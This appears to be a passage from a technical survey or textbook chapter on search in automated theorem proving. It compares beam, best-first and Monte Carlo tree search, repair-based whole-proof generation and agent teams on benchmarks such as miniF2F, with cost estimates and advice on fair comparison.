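AlphaGeometry, an early system with a checker, shows how much of a large beam can be unnecessary. It proves theorems in plane geometry (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*). A symbolic engine derives everything that follows from the given facts by fixed rules. If it doesn't reach the goal, a language model proposes a new point, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. The search keeps the 512 best sequences of added points, generates 32 continuations of each and runs for up to 16 rounds.

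Each problem had four GPUs for the language model, while 10,000 CPUs ran the engine for all 30 test problems. Each engine run takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. After the first rounds, a beam of 512 needs 16,384 runs per round, so checking accounts for nearly all the extra computation in a wider beam.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with a beam of 512. It still solved 21 with a beam of 8, and it also solved 21 with a beam of 512 when the search was limited to two rounds.

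| Search | New points tried, at most | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 0 | 14 |
| Beam 512, 2 rounds | 1,056 | 21 |
| Beam 8, 16 rounds | 3,872 | 21 |
| Beam 512, 16 rounds | 230,432 | 25 |

The middle column follows from the search settings. The first round starts from one state and tries 32 points, so a beam of 512 isn't full until the end of the second round. The engine alone solves 14 of the problems, and the full search solves 11 more. A beam of 8 solved 7 of those 11 with less than 2% of the full search's tries, and the other 4 took the rest.

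Whether those four problems justify a search 60 times as large depends on how valuable each proof is. They may well justify it in a competition or on an open problem. When a prover has thousands of theorems to attempt, it makes more sense to search with the small beam first and repeat the search with a larger one only for the theorems still unproved.

AlphaGeometry is now of historical interest, and its language model had only 151 million parameters. The result also depends on the symbolic engine, which handles all the ordinary deductions. Most of its proofs need only a few new points, so the search is much shallower than in Lean. A Lean proof may need dozens of tactics, which gives a small beam many more chances to discard the right path.

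### Setting the width in practice

The width is best settled on a small set of problems that won't be part of the final test.

1. **Measure the cost of an expansion.** Time the policy, the scorer and the checker separately, at a width of 1 and at a width of 32. If the checker restarts for each candidate, fix that before choosing a width.
2. **Make a pilot run.** For English proofs, compare a beam of 2 with a single chain, as Dalal and colleagues recommend. For Lean, try several expansion widths with the same number of tactics. A budget of 19,200 allows 4,800 expansions at width 4, 2,400 at width 8, 1,200 at width 16 and 600 at width 32.
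3. **Look at the score margins.** Record how far apart the scores are when the search has to choose.
4. **Set the width.** Take the narrowest one whose result is as good as the best, allowing for the variation between runs.

In the pilot run, the most informative problems for comparing two widths are those that only one width solves. If the search solves nine problems only at width 8 and seven only at width 16, the difference is too small to show which width is better, however many problems both solve. It also helps to record how the policy ranked each tactic used in a finished proof. If nearly all of them ranked in the top eight, a width of 32 is probably wasteful. These ranks are biased towards easy theorems, though, because they come only from proofs that the search found.

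Dalal and colleagues found that when Mistral answered high-school biology questions, with its own confidence as the score, the two highest scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 choices. In one case, a path to a wrong answer outscored a path to the right one by 0.009. The two highest scores can also be close because both candidates are right or are the same step in different words. For a beam of width k, the margin between the last candidate kept and the first one dropped is more informative, because that is where the search can lose a proof. The margin also has to be compared with the scorer's noise, which can be roughly estimated by rewording a few dozen steps and scoring them again.

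If the scorer's margins are smaller than the noise, a Lean prover can keep more states or switch to best-first search, which drops none, because Lean checks the proofs it finds. A search over English proofs has to rely on the scorer to choose one proof at the end, so the choice is close to random. In that case, it is better to use the budget to train the scorer and keep the beam at 1 or 2 until a new pilot run shows a gain from widening it.

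## What search gains over greedy decoding, and how it compares with other methods

The direct way to test whether search helps is to run the same model without it. Creswell and Shanahan did this for two systems, Selection-Inference and a model that writes its proofs freely, with the halter choosing the answer in each case. The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

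| Questions | Selection-Inference | With beam search | Free-writing model | With beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, one step | 98.3 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| ProofWriter, two steps | 94.1 | 98.1 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| ProofWriter, three steps | 82.4 | 92.0 | 84.8 | 90.3 |
| ProofWriter, five steps | 38.4 | 63.4 | 44.6 | 56.8 |
| EntailmentBank, no distractors | 72.4 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 82.9 |
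| EntailmentBank, with distractors | 55.9 | 72.9 | 60.3 | 76.2 |

Search raises Selection-Inference's accuracy by 1.1 points on one-step puzzles and by 25.0 points on five-step ones. Much of this difference arises because the system already gets 98.3% of one-step puzzles right without search, which leaves little to gain. Search removes a larger share of the errors on shorter puzzles, about two thirds on one-step and two-step puzzles compared with about 40% on five-step ones. It gains more points on puzzles with distractors (17.0) than on those without (10.8), but it removes about 39% of the errors in both cases.

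On ProofWriter, when the system gave an answer, it was almost always right at every depth. Most of its failures were proofs that ran out of steps before reaching an answer. Search therefore helped mainly by finishing more proofs, and less by correcting wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues measured a much smaller gain on EntailmentBank's Task 2. Search raised the share of completely correct proofs from 31.8% to 33.3%, or about five more of the 340 test questions. The standard error of that difference over five runs is about 0.9 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Search doubled the time per question, from 2.2 seconds to 4.4. Switching from generating the whole proof at once to generating it step by step had raised the share by 4.7 points and added only 0.3 seconds.

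The two papers measure different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Creswell and Shanahan count right answers to multiple-choice questions, and many different proofs can lead to a right answer. Yang and colleagues count proofs that match the reference in every step. Their search gained 2.3 points on a more lenient measure of whether the proof uses the right given statements, and the gain was more evident on long proofs.

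### How much of the RuleTaker gain is search?

NLProofS's largest gain came on RuleTaker, where the share of correct answers rose from 64.3% to 99.3%. Running the search with the policy's score alone shows that little of this gain came from searching.

| System | Correct proofs | Right answers | Right answers, two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy chain | 84.2% | 64.3% | 33.7% |
| Search, policy's score only | 91.4% | 67.0% | 47.2% |
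| Search, policy and verifier | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.4% |

Search alone accounted for only 2.7 points of the gain in right answers, and the other 32.3 came from the verifier's low scores for proofs of false statements. On two-step questions, the greedy chain did no better than guessing among the three possible answers.

The comparison lacks a useful control, a system that greedily writes one proof of the statement and one of its negation, then has the verifier score both. It might recover most of the 32.3 points without any search. When a search with a new scorer shows a large gain, this control is worth running before crediting the search.

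### Why long proofs leave more to gain

A simple model shows how the advantage of search grows with length. Suppose a proof needs n tactics, the policy samples the right one with probability p at each state, and Lean rejects every wrong one. A prover without search writes tactics until one fails and then starts the proof again. A prover with search goes back to the last good state and tries another tactic. The expected numbers of tactics are

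$$\frac{p^{-n}-1}{1-p}\ \text{ without search},\qquad \frac{n}{p}\ \text{ with search}.$$

With p = 0.5, this gives:

| Tactics in the proof | Starting again | Going back one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 62 | 10 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 20 |

Search saves nothing over repeated sampling on a one-step proof, but it saves a factor of 100 on a ten-step proof. Greedy decoding does worse than either method, because starting again produces the same tactics.

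Search helps most when Lean rejects a bad step immediately. If Lean accepts a useless tactic, as it did with `apply h5` in the cow proof, the search has to use scores to choose which state to return to. For proofs in English, a verifier checks steps less reliably than Lean does, so the savings are smaller.

Without search, Selection-Inference solved 38.4% of the five-step puzzles. Compounding errors explain only part of the difficulty, because keeping its one-step success rate of 98.3% at every step would have given 92%. The actual result corresponds to about 83% per step, so each step must be harder in the longer puzzles, perhaps because they offer more true but useless conclusions to draw.

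### What visit counts add

Best-first search expands each state once, so if the policy's few tactics there miss the right one, the search can't try that state again in the same attempt. If the scorer overrates a branch, the search stays in it until the scores drop. Li, Du and colleagues (2024) give these two weaknesses as their reasons for also trying Monte Carlo tree search in *HunyuanProver*, a system that proves theorems in Lean. Like Lample and colleagues' search, theirs repeats selection, expansion and back-propagation. Selection moves down from the theorem, choosing at each state the child with the highest total of score and exploration bonus. Expansion samples eight tactics at the state selection reaches, and back-propagation updates the visit counts along the path.

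The textbook method also has a simulation stage, which plays on from the new state to see how things turn out. Li and colleagues left it out. Their total for a state n is

$$U(n)=V(n)+c\,\sqrt{2\ln\frac{N(\text{parent})}{N(n)}},$$

where V is the score, N counts visits and c sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus grows while the search visits a state's siblings and shrinks when it visits the state itself.

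Suppose two states X and Y have the same parent, X scores 0.6, Y scores 0.4, and c is 0.2. If the scores stay fixed, the choices are as follows.

| Visits to X | Visits to Y | Total for X | Total for Y | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.64 | X |
| 2 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | X |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 | X |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.76 | Y |

After four visits to X, the search tries Y again even though Y's score has not improved. Best-first search would keep expanding states below X as long as any of them scored above 0.4.

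Li and colleagues' version can also expand a state several times. The number of tactics it samples on a return visit depends on the largest gap between the state's score and the score of any state below it. A large gap suggests the scorer scored the state inaccurately, so the search samples more tactics from it.

The results on miniF2F's test problems cover three successive versions of the policy. The first two score columns show best-first search, ranked by the policy's own probability or by a distance critic, which estimates how many more tactics are needed to finish the proof. The last column shows Monte Carlo tree search with a value function trained to predict whether a state leads to a proof.

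| Policy | Best-first, policy's probability | Best-first, distance critic | Monte Carlo, value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12 | 61.07% | – | 62.29% |
| Version 14 | 62.70% | 65.57% | 66.39% |
| Version 16 | 64.75% | 68.44% | – |

Monte Carlo tree search had the best result for both versions on which Li and colleagues ran it, but they changed the scorer along with the search. With version 14, it scored 3.7 points higher than best-first search using the policy's probability as the scorer. Best-first search gained 2.9 of those points from a better scorer alone. The remaining 0.8 points amount to two problems out of 244, and two runs of one system could differ by more than that by chance. Li and colleagues left separate tests of the search and the value function to future work, so their experiment doesn't show whether visit counts help.

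The distance critic's gain is clearer, because only the scorer changed. Search with the critic solved seven more problems with version 14 and nine more with version 16. The critic predicts the number of remaining tactics by starting with the range from 1 to 64 and repeatedly choosing the lower or upper half until one number remains. Li and colleagues expected the exact number to be hard to predict for complex states. With halving, an error in only the last choice changes the estimate by just one tactic.

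### The search or the policy?

The strongest argument that best-first search is enough came from BFS-Prover (Xin and colleagues, ACL 2025), which uses no value function or visit counts. The table compares it with two best-first provers that have a trained scorer, using the best score each reached with a stated budget. Lai and colleagues got the one-attempt figure for BFS-Prover by rerunning it.

| Prover | Trained scorer | Tactics at most | One attempt | All attempts |
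|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | yes | 4.9 million | 47.3% | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | yes | 1.9 million | – | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | no | 2.5 million | 55.5% | 70.8% |

The 72.95% that papers often cite for BFS-Prover is its pooled score, which took more tactics than the table shows. The result shows that a prover without Monte Carlo tree search could lead the field in early 2025. It doesn't show that best-first search is as good as Monte Carlo tree search, because the three provers also have different policies and nobody ran BFS-Prover's policy with both search methods. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used tree search with exploration bonuses and reached 63.5%, but it writes whole proofs, so it differs from BFS-Prover in even more ways.

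More search has a limited effect on a fixed policy. If each doubling of attempts kept adding the gain that Xin and colleagues measured, going from 70.8% to 95% would take more than three billion attempts per theorem.

BFS-Prover's successor reached 95.1% by other means. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search…*, kept the best-first search and improved what surrounds it. All the scores here pool several runs:

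- BFS-Prover, with 7 billion parameters, solved 73.0% of the test problems.
- BFS-Prover-V2, with the same number of parameters and much more training, solved 82.4%.
- The version with 32 billion parameters solved 86.1%.
- The same version with a planner solved 95.1%.

The training added 9.4 points, the larger model 3.7 and the planner 9.0. During training, the prover searched for proofs of about three million formal statements and learned from the proofs it found. It trained only on tactics to which it gave moderate probability, because it had nothing left to learn from very likely tactics, and very unlikely ones were often needlessly complicated. Whenever progress stalled, the current prover solved all the old problems again, usually with cleaner proofs, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on those proofs.

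The search's length normalisation rose to 2.0, outside the range from 0 to 1 that the first version allowed. If the formula is otherwise the same, a path of sixteen tactics with probability 0.8 each scores −0.014, and a single tactic needs a probability of about 0.99 to outrank it. The search goes almost straight down the tree from wherever it starts and relies on many attempts, each with randomly sampled tactics, to cover the alternatives.

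The planner is a general reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it works together with many copies of the prover:

1. The planner reads the theorem and writes a list of lemmas that would help to prove it.
2. Every copy of the prover runs its own best-first search on the first open lemma. When one finds a proof, the others stop.
3. The system adds the lemma to the assumptions for everything that follows.
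4. If the provers use up their budget on a lemma, the planner receives the theorem and all the lemmas proved so far, and writes a new plan.

The provers work on one lemma at a time because a failure may force a new plan, which would waste any work on later lemmas. A good plan greatly shortens the search. If Lean accepts two tactics at every state, an exhaustive search for a proof of twenty tactics may need over a million expansions, while four lemmas of five tactics each need at most 124 in total. The saving depends on the planner choosing true lemmas that together prove the theorem, and step 4 makes a new plan when they don't.

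### Writing whole proofs and repairing them

Most of the highest scores on miniF2F come from systems that sample many whole proofs of each theorem. A theorem counts as solved if Lean accepts any of them, and the score with N proofs per theorem is called pass@N.

Repair adds feedback to this process. When a proof fails, Lean returns an error message showing where and why, and the model writes a new version with that message in its input. Repair is also a search, but it works on whole drafts instead of partial proofs and uses error messages instead of scores. The table compares the two kinds of system, using figures that Xin, Zheng and colleagues compiled and figures from *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers work up to October 2026.

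| System | Method | Budget per theorem | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B | tactic search | pooled runs | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | whole proofs | 8,192 proofs | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | whole proofs | 8,192 proofs | 92.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | whole proofs with repair | 1,024 attempts | 92.6% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 with planner | lemmas, then tactic search | pooled runs | 95.1% |
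| Delta-Prover | lemmas and repair | 16,384 attempts | 95.9% |
| HILBERT | lemmas, whole proofs and repair | up to 11,300 model calls | 99.2% |
| Seed-Prover | nested rounds of repair | total not disclosed | 99.6% |

The cleanest comparison comes from Goedel-Prover-V2, which solved slightly more problems with repair than without it, in an eighth as many attempts. An attempt with repair can include several drafts, though, so the reduction in tokens is less than eightfold.

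The systems near the top also split the theorem into lemmas. BFS-Prover-V2, which uses tactic search, is one of them, so having a planner that splits the theorem seems to matter more than the choice between tactic search and whole-proof generation. Without a planner, its 32-billion-parameter tactic prover trailed the whole-proof prover of the same size by about six points on miniF2F. On the undergraduate problems of ProofNet, it solved 41.4%, against 37.1% for the much larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

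Tactic provers tend to write shorter proofs because they receive the proof state after each tactic and can try Lean's automation on it. One competition problem defines a function f on the integers by f(n) = n − 3 when n is at least 1,000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) otherwise, and asks for a proof that f(84) = 997. BFS-Prover-V2 proved it with the single tactic `simp [h₁, h₀]`, which applies the two defining rules repeatedly. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote out the intermediate values in more than 2,000 lines. Xin, Zheng and colleagues chose this example to support their argument, but a whole-proof model could have written the same one-line proof.

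Some systems combine the two approaches. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*, start from a proof in English. Their system first writes the sequence of Lean proof states that the English argument passes through. It then runs a small search for tactics that lead from each state to the next, using Lean's errors to correct failures. They report that the system needs far fewer model calls than earlier methods.

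They also found that following the English proof can be a mistake. One miniF2F problem takes natural numbers a, m and c that add up to 12 and asks for an upper bound on an expression in them. The English proof uses an inequality between means. The Lean proof checks all 2,197 combinations of values from 0 to 12. They therefore prompt the model to ignore the English argument when it can try all cases.

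### miniF2F in 2026, and search without a language model

Seed-Prover solved 243 of miniF2F's 244 test problems in July 2025, and Jiang and colleagues' table lists no higher score more than a year later. The benchmark can therefore no longer rank the strongest systems, and newer test sets draw on graduate algebra, analysis and open research questions instead.

Provers without a language model have also improved. ViaLean, which Xu presented in October 2026, solved 50.0% of problems with one attempt each. Lean's older automation, `tidy`, had solved 18.0%, and the newer `grind` had solved 32.4%. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 needed 32 sampled proofs per problem to reach the same 50.0%.

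ViaLean has no policy to rank its candidates, so it sorts them by kind of reasoning, such as rewriting, contradiction or working backwards from the goal, and takes one from each kind in turn. This keeps rewriting, which produces far more candidates than most other kinds, from crowding them out. The prover also tries short sequences of tactics before committing to one.

BFS-Prover solved 55.5% of miniF2F in one attempt, only about 13 problems more than Xu's result with an untrained program. Some of BFS-Prover's proofs also rely mostly on Lean's automation. It proved an inequality from the 1964 International Mathematical Olympiad with a single call to `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear arithmetic, plus three hints. The policy chose the tactic and the hints. A learned prover's score on miniF2F is therefore more informative alongside a symbolic prover's score on the same problems.

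### How the agents of 2026 search

The largest formal proofs of 2026 came from teams of agents, language models that plan, call tools and revise their work over long periods. Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days, with occasional high-level direction from people. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to prove that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations and driven by a smooth force can reach unbounded velocity in finite time. According to Jiang and colleagues, the agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

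Much less is public about how the agents choose what to work on. Jiang and colleagues report the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort but give no rule for which unfinished arguments an agent should extend or abandon. They note that the research model was internal, so outsiders can inspect the proof more easily than they can repeat its discovery.

Anthropic's agents used Prove2Me, a platform where people set target statements and agents contribute proof sketches. The unproved lemmas in each sketch become separate tasks for other agents. The platform checks each finished proof and lets later proofs reuse it. This resembles the and-or search over goals described earlier, except that an agent chooses which open lemma to work on, whereas a prover would use a score. Another platform, TheoremDB, lets agents look up a proof state and see which tactics others have tried on it, what happened, and what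 resources each attempt used. This serves the same purpose as merging identical states within one search.

*Numina Fuse* (2026) describes a similar change in a system for writing formal mathematics. During 2026, the system moved from a fixed sequence of stages towards a coordinating agent that decides which task to hand out next. The parts that lasted were the stored state of the project, the Lean tools and the checking, none of which depended on a particular model.

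### Comparing searches fairly

The usual baseline, one greedy proof, is too weak because it uses only a fraction of the compute that search uses. NLProofS took twice as long as the model without search, so a fairer baseline would generate two proofs and use the verifier to choose between them. In Lean, a BFS-Prover attempt may run 1,200 tactics, which is enough for at least sixty independent attempts of up to twenty tactics each, with no search. If those attempts solve nearly as many theorems, the search isn't worth its complexity.

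Tactic searches report their budgets as attempts, widths and expansions, while whole-proof systems report the number of proofs. Jiang and colleagues warn that these units generally can't be converted into each other, so a comparison has to start from tokens and checking time. If a tactic takes 25 tokens and a whole proof, including the reasoning before it, takes 5,000, then BFS-Prover's full budget is about 61 million tokens and 8,192 whole proofs are about 41 million. At 45 milliseconds per tactic, the average that Shen and Shi measured, BFS-Prover's budget also needs up to 31 hours of checking per theorem. A token from a model with 671 billion parameters usually costs more than one from a model with 7 billion, so the price of a run is worth reporting too.

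Papers should report the number of attempts per theorem with every score. InternLM2.5-StepProver solves 47.3% of miniF2F with one attempt and 65.9% with 256. BFS-Prover solves 55.5% with one attempt, so InternLM2.5-StepProver looks either eight points worse or ten points better, depending on which of its figures a paper quotes. For a score pooled over several runs, papers should report the total budget of all the runs, because trying more settings can raise the score by itself and readers can't otherwise tell how many were tried.

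BFS-Prover's score varied within a range of three to four points between runs, which is wider than many of the gaps between published systems. Running each system three to five times is enough to reveal which gaps could be due to this variation. It is better to repeat a comparison that needs little compute than to run one that needs a lot only once.

When the best systems have nearly solved a benchmark, it is more useful to compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. The third round of First Proof, a 2026 test with ten research-level problems and human referees, is an example. According to Jiang and colleagues, a system called ProofCouncil passed nine problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra, with a single call per problem, passed seven for $36. The two systems used different models and tools, so the gap can't be attributed to the extra calls alone. Giving Astra the same $1,888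 to spend on many proofs per problem would have made a more informative comparison.
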